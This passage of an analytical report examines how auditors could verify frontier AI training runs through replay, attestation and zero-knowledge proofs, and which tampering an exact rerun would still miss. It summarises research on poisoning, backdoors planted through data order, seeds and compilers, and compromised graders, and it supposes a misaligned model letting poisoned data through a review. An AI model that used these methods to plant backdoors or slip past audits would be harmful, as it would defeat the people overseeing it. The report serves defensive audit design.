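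### A proposal to prove random steps of a frontier run

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued that proofs could cover frontier pretraining if the auditor checked only a random sample of the work. Their paper, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, sets out a design that nobody has built:

1. Before training, the company publishes one hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the model and training method.
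2. It trains deterministically. At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results per layer and add the hashes to a public chain.
3. A device that belongs to the auditor hashes the traffic between servers, so that the company can't invent a training run that never took place.
4. The company saves the weights at every step. For a model of 405 billion parameters, 100 steps take up 81 terabytes.
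5. After the hashes are final, the auditor picks a step and some of its results at random. The company repeats the step on its GPUs and proves that the values match the published hashes and follow from the stated operations.

The company does the rerun instead of the auditor, so the design depends on determinism as much as replay does. But the proof would cover the actual floating-point arithmetic, including its rounding, rather than a whole-number approximation.

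The quick matrix check described above can't be used here because it adds the numbers in a different order from the GPU, so rounding would make even a correct answer fail. The design instead recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each large matrix product. This finds an error almost every time if 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, and about 99 times in 100 if 0.1 per cent are wrong. It would probably miss a change to a few entries among millions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that training with 8-bit whole numbers would make the quick check usable again, but that no frontier model is trained this way. Open-1B, which came out three months later, used this format for most of its multiplications.

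For a $100 million run of a 405-billion-parameter model, determinism and hashing would add an estimated 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training. The determinism figure comes from tests with a seven-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Splitting each layer across GPUs, as large runs often do, would cost more until someone writes a faster communication routine. Proving one full training step would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000. Proving 10 full steps and running about 10,600 smaller checks would cost an estimated $326,000.

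That programme would suit the paper's main purpose, enforcing legal limits on computing power, because a company that broke such a limit would have to misreport a large part of its training. An insider could tamper with a much smaller part. If someone had put one poisoned example into each of 300 steps in a run of 100,000, ten full-step proofs would have about a 3 per cent chance of including any of those steps. The smaller checks would reach more steps but test much less of each. Proving every step would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget.

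The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models and traffic inside a server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and think a working prototype is possible in about three years. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass, which calculates the weight updates, in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They say nobody has done this for a complete language model, and their first target is a model with only a million parameters. If this can't be done, they would have to redesign the system.

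### Cost, secrecy and trust compared

| | Full replay | Attested training | Zero-knowledge proof of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | At least as much as the original run | 11–24% on one eight-GPU server, unmeasured across servers | About 1,000 times the training step for LoRA |
| What the auditor sees | Data, code and weights | Hashes and a signed statement | Commitments and a proof |
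| What the auditor trusts | Their own machines and software | Chip makers, firmware, physical security and the measured code | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
| Needs deterministic training | Yes | No | The sampled proposal does |
| Ready for use on language models | Yes, with matching hardware | On one server | Only for small fine-tuning jobs |

The best argument for zero-knowledge proofs is that they keep information secret, but that secrecy has limits. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs usually hide the data but reveal the training method, which may also be a trade secret. The sampled proposal keeps the method private by giving the auditor only a hash of it. Someone the auditor trusts still has to read the method and the data, because proof that a model came from secret inputs is no reassurance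 if the insider wrote those inputs.

When a company checks its own staff, hiding the data from the auditor may not justify a thousandfold increase in computing, because an internal security team can usually see the data anyway. If the auditor is an outsider, the company could run the replay inside an enclave on its own server, which takes less computing. The auditor would check the enclave's attestation and learn whether the hashes matched, and the data would stay on the company's premises. This adds the overhead of confidential mode to that of replay, and the auditor would have to trust the chip makers, but companies can already buy the necessary hardware.

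*Training Witnesses*, by Liu and Sharma (2026), offers another compromise. A program running beside the training job records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a few randomly chosen steps exactly. On a two-billion-parameter model, this increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. The method is meant for researchers who want others to believe their results. Its practical version assumes that the person running the training can't copy or alter the recording program, whose code is deliberately hard to understand. An insider with full control of the server and months to study the program might be able to do either. Running the program in an enclave would be safer.

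Unlike replay and proofs, attestation can cover events that nobody can repeat. Reinforcement learning may depend on a live website or a human grader, and no calculation can establish what the website returned or the grader answered. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves, in a standard theoretical model, that zero-knowledge proofs cannot cover every computation that relies on outside answers, even if the company and the auditor have far more time than the computation took. It also proves that the problem disappears if the source signs each answer.

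Few websites sign their pages in a form that an auditor could use later. A recording machine running an attested program could fetch each page, sign it and pass it to the agent. The signature would show that the page arrived at that machine and that nobody changed it afterwards. An insider could still plant text on the website before the machine fetched the page, and the machine would then record and sign the planted text.

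## What it would cost to rerun a frontier checkpoint, and who could do it

Companies can already replay deterministic training on matching hardware. Whether they can afford to depends on the size of the original run and how much of it they repeat:

cost of the audit = C × r × d + S

Here C is the compute cost of the original run, r is the share of the run that the auditor replays, d is the slowdown factor from determinism, and S is the cost of storing checkpoints and logs. For example, replaying a tenth of a $100 million run with a slowdown factor of 1.2 and $1 million of storage costs $13 million.

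The original run has to be deterministic too, which adds C × (d − 1) to its cost. In this example that is $20 million, more than the audit, and replaying a smaller share doesn't reduce it. The added cost depends heavily on the software. UniMatch lengthens a training step by at most 4 per cent, but it doesn't make the whole update deterministic. Open-1B's software was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. The estimates below use a slowdown of 1.2, near the low end of what Xia and colleagues measured on matching GPUs.

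### Three training budgets

DeepSeek published an unusually complete budget for an earlier model. Training took 2.788 million NVIDIA H800 GPU hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Post-training took only 5,000 of those hours, or $10,000.

The model card that DeepSeek (2026) released with V4 gives no such figure, but the older budget allows an estimate. Pretraining V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, uses 49 billion parameters for each token instead of 37 billion, and it trained on 33 trillion tokens:

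180,000 × (49 ÷ 37) × 33 ≈ 7.9 million GPU-hours, or about $16 million

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) instead divide the number of calculations in a run by the number a GPU actually completes in an hour, then multiply by the hourly price. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per active parameter per token, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro. If the GPUs reach a quarter of their peak 8-bit speed, the estimated cost is about $14 million. The two methods give similar estimates, although neither accounts for the changes in V4's design.

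Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost far more to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training took 246 million H100 GPU-hours and cost $490 million. The estimate depends on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. But it finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so newer models may well have cost more. The growth isn't steady. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* describes one exception.

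The next table applies the formula, leaving out storage. I assumed that post-training cost a tenth as much as pretraining for V4-Pro and made up half the total cost for Grok 4.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original computing | $5.6 million | $17 million | $490 million |
| Extra cost of a deterministic original | $1.1 million | $3.5 million | $98 million |
| Rerunning everything | $6.7 million | $21 million | $590 million |
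| Rerunning post-training only | $12,000 | $1.9 million | $290 million |
| Replaying 1 per cent of the run | $67,000 | $210,000 | $5.9 million |

With a 6.7-fold slowdown, rerunning Grok 4's training would cost $3.3 billion, and the original run, which would also have to be deterministic, would cost the same amount. A frontier company would therefore do better to replay on the same type of GPU as the original run, even though it would then depend on the same drivers and libraries.

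Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that at 2026 prices, full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model would not be a meaningful duty for most organisations. For the companies that train such models, however, the final run is a small part of spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and for 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the smaller Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. At those rates, making every final run deterministic and repeating it in full would have added about 13 per cent to OpenAI's research computing bill and 32 per cent to MiniMax's. The estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that a full rerun is expensive but possible for these companies.

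A rerun may look even more affordable next to current budgets. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a $590 million rerun would equal less than six days of spending.

A rerun can delay a release by less time than the original run took. If the company saves checkpoints, separate clusters can replay different parts of the run at the same time, starting before the original finishes. Each cluster has to add numbers in the original order, either by using the same arrangement of GPUs or by imitating that arrangement, as the Open-1B audit program does.

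### Rerunning post-training alone

Rerunning only the post-training in the DeepSeek-V3 budget saves 99.8 per cent of the computing. The saving has shrunk as companies have put more into reinforcement learning. An unofficial online guide, also titled *DeepSeek-V4*, puts post-training for the intermediate model V3.2 at more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing for this stage of Grok 4 as it had for Grok 3, which made it equal to pretraining, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier posting record benchmark scores* (2025). The coding company Cursor spent more on reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 than on pretraining the base, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied.

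Post-training is therefore no longer cheap to check. But it probably accounts for a larger share of the model's behaviour than it used to, so rerunning it also covers more of what an insider might want to change.

Part of the expense may be avoidable. Generating rollouts leaves much of a GPU's capacity idle, and Denain and Wu accordingly assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. An auditor doesn't have to generate the rollouts again if the software allows the single-pass check that Xin and colleagues' results make possible. Suppose that generation took 70 per cent of the post-training hours, and that checking a finished answer takes a tenth as long as generating it. The replay would then need

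0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

of the original hours, and the bill for Grok 4's post-training would fall from $290 million to about $110 million. Both percentages are only illustrative, and running the graders and tools again would add to the total.

A rerun of post-training starts from the base checkpoint, so it cannot show that the base is clean, however cheap the rerun becomes. Many products can also share one base. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. If an insider had poisoned that base, all of those models would still have passed a perfect replay of their post-training.

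Reusing a base model also spreads the cost of checking it across the models built on it. If a company spent $290 million to rerun pretraining once and built three models on the same base, the check would cost less than $100 million per model. The company could sell the first model while the rerun was still going, and replace it if the hashes didn't match.

### The odds of finding a tampered step

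For V4-Pro and Grok 4, replaying a random 1 per cent of the run would cost much less than rerunning post-training. If a run has N steps, an insider tampered with m of them, and the auditor replays k, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of N. C(N − m, k) counts the choices that miss all m tampered steps. For example, there are 120 ways to choose three steps out of ten. If two of the ten were tampered with, 56 of those choices miss both, so the auditor has a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one.

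For a run of 10,000 steps, the formula gives these results:

| Tampered steps | Chance of detection with 100 replayed steps | Steps to replay for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 92% | 91 |
| 50 | 40% | about 450 |
| 10 | 10% | about 2,060 |
| 1 | 1% | 9,000 |

The formula assumes that an exact replay exposes any tampered step it reaches. It also assumes that the auditor picks the steps at random after the company has committed to its records, so that the insider can't avoid the chosen ones.

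The insider can still lower the chance of detection by altering fewer steps. Putting one poisoned example in each of 300 steps would carry a 95 per cent chance of detection, but packing the same 300 examples into three steps would reduce it to 3 per cent.

With batches as small as those Seddik and colleagues tested, putting all the poisoned examples in one batch would make them easier to detect, because they would dominate the update. Frontier batches are much larger, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports batches of up to 94.4 million tokens for its larger model. If each poisoned example were 1,000 tokens long, all 300 would make up about 0.3 per cent of such a batch, so the loss and the size of the update might look normal. A model may not learn a lasting backdoor from one step, but an insider could poison a handful of steps and still have a good chance that a 1 per cent sample of steps would miss them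 all.

Sampling is therefore good at finding tampering that runs through much of the training, such as an altered grader, a wrong setting or a steady supply of unlisted data, but it is poor at finding a swapped checkpoint or a few bad batches. To catch those, a company has to replay every step. This makes the most sense for post-training, which usually has fewer steps and whose data insiders know well. The company could then sample the pretraining run, though this gives little protection against a small change.

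*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which is about how governments could check that companies obey rules on large training runs, suggests a way to get more from a limited budget. A company must commit to its training transcript before it knows how the inspector will test it, so the inspector can keep a set of secret tests, as nuclear inspectors do. An auditor inside a company could similarly combine random replays with tests that the training team has never seen. Shavit also assumes that cheats will break the rules only if they can still appear innocent. A 40 per cent risk of exposure might stop such a person, but might not stop a spy using someone else's login.

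### Storage and the distance between checkpoints

With random sampling, the auditor has to start from the last checkpoint saved before the sampled part of the run, as with Open-1B. The company must therefore either store many checkpoints or pay for extra replaying.

Shavit warned that each checkpoint of a large model might take up terabytes. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight during training, and its optimizer, Muon, also uses a running average of past gradients for nearly every weight. If the average is also 32 bits, a checkpoint takes up eight bytes per parameter, or 12.8 terabytes.

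At the largest batch size, 33 trillion tokens come to about 350,000 steps. Each step would have cost about $45, or $54 to replay if the replay takes 1.2 times as long. The following table assumes that storage costs $20 per terabyte per month and that the auditor checks 100 random steps.

| Checkpoint saved every | Total size | Storage for one year | Cost of replaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 4.5 million terabytes | $1.1 billion | $5,400 |
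| 100 steps | 45,000 terabytes | $11 million | $270,000 |
| 1,000 steps | 4,500 terabytes | $1.1 million | up to $2.7 million |

Saving every step would cost far more than repeating the whole run. Saving a checkpoint about every 630 steps would be cheapest, with storage and replay costing $1.7 million each. The auditor would replay about 31,500 steps to reach the 100 chosen ones, and would check 9 per cent of the run by comparing hashes along the way. The audit would cost $3.4 million, about a sixth of the price of rerunning all of pretraining. Storing checkpoints for less time would reduce the cost, but would leave fewer of them for an investigator who became suspicious later.

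The auditor could save money by choosing whole blocks between checkpoints instead of scattered steps. If the insider chose the 250 tampered steps at random, a block of 100 steps has the same 92 per cent chance of including at least one as 100 scattered steps. But if the insider put all 250 into three neighbouring blocks out of 100, the chance of picking one of those blocks would be only 3 per cent.

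Storage is a much smaller problem in post-training. Saving a V4-Pro checkpoint every 100 steps of a 10,000-step run would take 1,280 terabytes and cost about $26,000 a month. The logs would take up even less space. At four bytes per token, the 16.6 billion answer tokens from UniMatch's 300-step experiment would fit in 66 gigabytes, and all of V4-Pro's pretraining text would take up about as much space as ten checkpoints. Records of what agents did in their sandboxes could be larger, since DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

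### Who has the machines

Few organisations could rerun a frontier model's training in full. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. With a 1.2× slowdown, rerunning Grok 4's training would take 295 million H100-hours.

| Developer | Capacity, in H100s | Time to rerun Grok 4 on 5 per cent of it |
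|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 141 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 155 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 207 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 247 days |
| SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok | 615,000 | 400 days |

A university with 1,000 H100s would need 34 years for a rerun. The table somewhat overstates the developers' capacity, because their fleets mix several kinds of chips and an exact replay may need one particular kind.

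The organisations with enough machines are therefore mostly the developer, its competitors and the cloud companies. No developer would willingly give a competitor its weights, data and training code. Cloud companies are more plausible hosts for a rerun, since Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A developer could train with one cloud company and replay with another, so no single administrator would have access to both sets of machines. Both clouds would have to offer the same type of GPU in a compatible arrangement, and the developer would have to protect a second copy of its most valuable files from theft.

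### A data centre that both sides trust

Shavit proposes a "trusted cluster" for cases where the developer and the inspector don't trust each other. The cluster would have no outside connections, and both sides would have to trust its chips. The developer would first give the inspector only hashes of its training transcript. Later, the developer would bring the data, code and checkpoints into the cluster, which would check them against the hashes and replay selected segments. The inspector would learn whether the checks had passed but would not see the files.

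Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider the same idea for treaties between states in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" and list it among the things governments would have to start developing early. Each side would worry that the other had hidden something in the hardware, either to steal secrets or to falsify the results.

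The size of the cluster depends on how much of the run it has to replay. Rerunning Grok 4 in 90 days would take about 137,000 H100s. With Epoch AI's allowances for networking, cooling and other equipment, they would need about 230 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, so one of this size might cost about $9 billion. Replaying 1 per cent of the run in the same time would take about 1,400 GPUs and a cluster costing roughly $90 million. Several developers could share the smaller cluster, but the check would still have the weakness of a 1 per cent sample.

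Hatta notes that independent testers rebuild open-source programs and publish the results. Hatta suggests that a consortium could do the same for AI models, starting with small ones and rebuilding only parts of the larger ones. This would suit open models such as Open-1B, but the owner of a secret model would still need the closed cluster.

### A second team inside the company

If a company mainly fears its own employees, a separate security team could do the replay on the company's premises, where the data and weights already are, so it doesn't need a neutral data centre. The team has to be independent of the people and systems it is checking, because repeating the job on the same cluster would prove little, as the ByteDance case suggests.

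The training team could send its commitments to the security team as the run proceeds, and the security team would store them where the training team had no write access. The security team would have its own logins, administrators and reserved GPUs. It would compile the training software itself from reviewed source code and fetch any prebuilt packages by hash, to guard against substitutions like the one in OpenAI's package service.

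Both teams would probably use the same GPU model and drivers, since the cheaper kind of replay depends on matching hardware. They would also answer to the same executives, who might cut the second team's budget or order it to approve a bad result. The second team could limit this risk by also sending the commitments and results to someone outside the company. An outsider who held only hashes could not tell what was in the model, but could tell if the company later changed the record or deployed a file with a different hash.

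### Embedded assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outsiders work more closely with them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees now had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what they write but cannot veto the reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

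Neither "employee-like" access nor an agreed scope necessarily includes training logs. A careful laboratory doesn't let most of its own employees see those records, so an assessor with ordinary staff access might not see them either. It would be useful to ask both companies whether an assessor may read the complete transcript of a run, including the discarded rollouts and failed jobs.

Even if the assessors had all the logs, they would need a replay to find an unlogged batch, and replaying a frontier run takes thousands of GPUs. The company could lend them the GPUs and keep the data on its premises, while the assessors held the commitments, chose the steps to replay at random and brought their own build of the software. Six people could run such an audit, but they would need hardware attestation or physical access to know that the borrowed machines were running their software.

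### What developers say about their own training

Developers that describe deterministic training, such as Google, ByteDance and DeepSeek, usually present it as a way to find faults. But an insider with permission to change the training job could tamper with it even if the system were perfectly reliable.

DeepSeek's statements about its data are much less specific. Its model card says that pretraining used public and licensed data, and that its research team produced the question-and-answer pairs for later training, a small portion of which may be based on what users typed. The card doesn't list datasets or hashes that an outsider could compare with a training record. Any user text in the data also gives the company a reason to withhold it from an outside auditor, although DeepSeek says it removes anything that could identify a person.

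The V4 report is more useful on how the training ran, and shows how much a complete transcript would have to contain. When the loss jumped, an automatic system rolled training back to an earlier point and temporarily changed how the model assigned tokens to its specialised parts. The software also rounded some gradients up or down at random before the GPUs exchanged them. The cluster's scheduler could interrupt any job at any time to make room for a more urgent one. To get the same weights, an auditor would need a record of every rollback, temporary change and random seed.

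## Tampering that an exact rerun would not reveal

If a company replays every recorded step of post-training and gets exactly the deployed weights, that rules out false records of those steps and a swapped checkpoint at the end. An insider could still have tampered with the approved data, the random seed, the tools, the approvals or the system around the model, and the hashes would still match.

### Approved data that is already poisoned

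A replay trains on whatever the reviewers approved, so any poison they missed goes into both the original model and the rerun. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

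The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens for the largest models, which had 13 billion parameters. If the clean documents were equally long, there were about 155 million of them, and a reviewer would have to read 1.4 million at random for a 90 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. Post-training data is easier to review. If an insider got 300 poisoned examples approved along with 50,000 good ones, a reviewer who could recognise the poison would have the same chance after reading about 385.

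Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. An insider therefore doesn't need to add more poisoned examples as the company's dataset grows.

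A backdoor from pretraining might fade before release. In another of their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, but they didn't test whether any would survive realistic post-training. Later training can also strengthen a backdoor, even when the company runs that training honestly. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) examines this case, in which an attacker poisons a checkpoint and then has no access to the reinforcement learning that follows. A replay of that stage would match the original run exactly.

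In those experiments, the poisoned model sent users' questions to a server the attacker controlled, and the server's replies could influence training. Blocking network access during training would close that channel. The company would also have to audit the earlier stages to find the backdoor itself.

### Traits in data that looks unrelated

Reviewers can't always recognise poisoned training data by reading it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) told one model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers. The second model sometimes named cats as its favourite animal, although its fine-tuning data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues called this effect subliminal learning.

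The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the system prompt. One model trained with its default system prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals when given that prompt, but in only about 13 per cent when given none.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, produced a stronger form that passed between different families of models. None of the 11 data-level defences they tested reliably stopped it, not even filters given a full description of the attack. They didn't test human reviewers. Unlike Souly and colleagues' backdoors, this kind of poisoning depended for its success on the percentage of data that was poisoned, and most of the tests used entirely poisoned datasets. An insider would struggle to do this with a few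 hundred examples, but could poison a large share of the data by tampering with a model that writes it.

A lineage record therefore has to cover both the data and the models that generated it. For each generated dataset, it should include the generator's weights, its full instructions, the random seeds and the filter that chose which outputs to keep. The instructions matter because the generator's obsession with cats came from a prompt, so the hash of its weights would have looked normal. If generation is deterministic, an auditor can regenerate a sample and compare it with the approved dataset.

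The generator also needs a lineage record. Suppose model A writes training data for model B, and model B later grades the answers of model C. If investigators find that someone poisoned A, they can use the records to trace its influence to B and C. Without those links, the company could replay the training of B and C exactly and still have no particular reason to suspect either. The list of ancestors can grow quickly when a model learns from many teachers, as DeepSeek-V4 did.

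Even complete provenance records only show investigators where to look. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining them with audits of both the data and the trained model. In their tests, asking the models direct questions revealed something odd about the simpler poisoned models but worked much less well on those with a trigger.

### Clean data in a chosen order

An insider may be able to influence a model by changing only the order of its training data. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards a target. One example has a target of 1 and the other a target of −1. Training on them in that order moves the weight to 0.5 and then to −0.25, while the opposite order moves it to −0.5 and then to 0.25.

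Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, used this effect against small classifiers. They reduced one image classifier's accuracy from 90.5 per cent to about 78 per cent by changing only the order of the batches. They also planted backdoors by selecting genuine images that, together, changed the weights much as poisoned images would.

| How the researchers trained the image classifier | Images with the trigger that it labelled as the attacker wanted |
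|---|---|
| Genuine images in random order | About 10% |
| Images altered to include the trigger | Over 99% |
| Selected genuine images, with access to the model | Up to 91% |
| Selected genuine images, without access to the model | Up to 68% |

The results for the selected images varied widely, and a second trigger was much less effective. The backdoor method could also use some images repeatedly and leave others out. An auditor could look for this by checking that each approved example appears in the log as many times as planned. That check wouldn't detect an attack that used every example once in a harmful order.

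*Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports a weaker effect from ordering. The chosen order reduced accuracy modestly over five passes through the data, but the model kept learning. Shumailov and colleagues expect their attack to become more effective with larger datasets, which would make language models more vulnerable. But their experiments used small classifiers, so the danger to a frontier model remains speculative.

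### A seed chosen on purpose

An insider can also influence training through the random seed, without changing the data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company uses the right data and the right algorithm, but hides a pattern in the random numbers that training starts from. Anyone who knows the pattern can then reverse the model's decision on an application by changing the application slightly.

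Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple models, no efficient test can detect such a backdoor, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that some mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built a version with ordinary scientific software in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), and their statistical tests could not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones. If the company had logged the random numbers, a replay would reproduce the backdoored model exactly.

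The proof doesn't extend to large language models. In the main type of model it covers, training never changes the random numbers that hide the pattern, whereas pretraining a language model changes its starting weights. In post-training, the seed mainly affects the order of the examples and the choice of tokens in rollouts.

An insider can also exploit ordinary variation between seeds, but only slightly. Chang, Kuo and colleagues estimated a data recipe's average vulnerability to adversarial harmful prompts. With only one pretraining seed and one post-training seed, the estimate had a standard error of 3.4 percentage points. If that variation follows a bell curve, someone who trained 20 models from scratch and released the most vulnerable would increase vulnerability by about six points on average. That is a small increase, and few insiders could hide the 20 pretraining runs needed to get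 it.

Inspecting the random numbers isn't a reliable way to detect tampering. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with a random number generator so that a standard procedure misjudged a model's robustness by a factor of up to 81. The generator still passed the tests that NIST, the American standards agency, suggests. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) found that machine-learning frameworks have no common policy for setting seeds, and that poor choices of seed include a fixed piece of text or the computer's clock. An auditor therefore needs to know where the seed came from, as Shumailov and colleagues also concluded.

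Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor could supply the randomness, the trainer could prove they drew it properly, or several parties could draw it together. For example, the training team might pick 412 and the security team 808. Each team sends the other a hash of its number, and then both reveal their numbers. The teams add the numbers, divide by 997 and use the remainder, 223, as the seed. If either team picked at random, the other could not have steered the result. In practice, the numbers would have to be much longer so nobody could guess them from the hashes. The last team to reveal could still refuse if it disliked the result, so a refusal should count as a failed audit.

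The training seed can also come from a public number that nobody could have known in advance. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes it from the previous block of a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers.

The company has to commit to its data, code and settings before the seed is drawn, or an insider could choose them to suit the seed. It also has to log every run it abandons. Otherwise the insider could keep finding reasons to restart until a favourable seed came up. The scheme by Choi and colleagues has a similar weakness. The trainer can try many values of the random number that helps determine the seed, which a joint draw would prevent.

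### Tools that reproduce the fault

If a tool is compromised, an auditor who uses the same tool will reproduce the fault. Ken Thompson gave the classic example in his 1984 essay "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler turns source code that people can read into a program that a computer can run. Thompson described a compiler with two alterations. The first added a secret password to the login program whenever the compiler compiled it, and the second added both alterations to any new copy of the compiler. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source code, and anyone who used the altered compiler to rebuild it from the clean source would still get an altered compiler.

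*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) uses a second, unrelated compiler to check a suspect compiler for malicious code that is absent from its source. The investigator first compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The resulting program has different bits from the suspect compiler, because the two compilers translate code differently, but it should do the same job. The investigator then uses this program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains no such code, the final program should match, bit for bit, what the suspect compiler produces from its own source. The method requires deterministic compilers and fails if both contain the same malicious code. It also can't show that the source is harmless, so somebody still has to read it.

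An independently written version of RepOps would provide a similar check on Open-1B's training, but both versions would still reproduce the effects of a malicious line in the approved training code.

Compiling a finished model to run efficiently can also activate a backdoor. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) presents models that behaved normally before compilation but had a working backdoor afterwards. The attack exploits small numerical changes from compilation, so the compiler doesn't have to be malicious. An exact rerun of the training would not detect this, because it would produce the same weights as the original run. As with compressed weights, the company should evaluate the version that customers will use.

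An exact rerun would also fail to reveal a compromised grader in reinforcement learning. If the approved grader gives higher scores to answers that favour a certain company, the original run and the rerun will both reward those answers. Rando and Tramèr, cited by Souly and colleagues, planted a backdoor by poisoning the human preference data used to train a grader.

Even an accidental fault in a grader can go undetected. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* cites OpenAI's "goblin" episode, in which OpenAI traced odd behaviour in a released model to a reward signal. The problem had gone unnoticed until a leaked system prompt drew public attention. An exact rerun would not have revealed the fault, because it would have reproduced the same behaviour.

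The grader needs its own lineage record, and the company can also test it directly. For example, testers could take an answer that recommends one firm, replace the name with a competitor's, and see whether the score changes. This test is easy to run, but it detects tampering only if the testers try the right name and, for a backdoored grader, include the trigger.

### Approvers who are also the attackers

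An executive could get poisoned data approved through the normal process, and an exact rerun would confirm only that the company had trained on the data it approved. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives may be able to influence the internal reviews meant to stop them. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence of what can happen when powerful people face little accountability. They also worry about junior researchers, who work directly on training and attract less attention than executives.

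*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that even leading developers have acknowledged they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. It proposes that developers report on their defences, mainly to regulators and in confidence, because the details could help an attacker.

Random assignment makes it harder to arrange a friendly review. Suppose a company has 20 qualified reviewers and two of them are corrupt. If an insider can choose the two who review a dataset, the insider will choose those two. If the company draws them at random after the insider submits the data, the chance of getting both corrupt reviewers is

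(2 ÷ 20) × (1 ÷ 19) = 1 ÷ 190, or about 0.5 per cent

This works only if a single honest reviewer can block the data and no executive can overrule or dismiss the reviewers.

Copies of one AI model are not independent reviewers, because a hidden loyalty in one would be in all of them. A misaligned model that reviewed its successor's training data could also easily let poisoned data through. The company should therefore include people, or models with a different lineage, among the reviewers.

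If the company's leaders may be corrupt, somebody outside their control has to examine the data and code, because holding the hashes isn't enough.

### The Grok prompt

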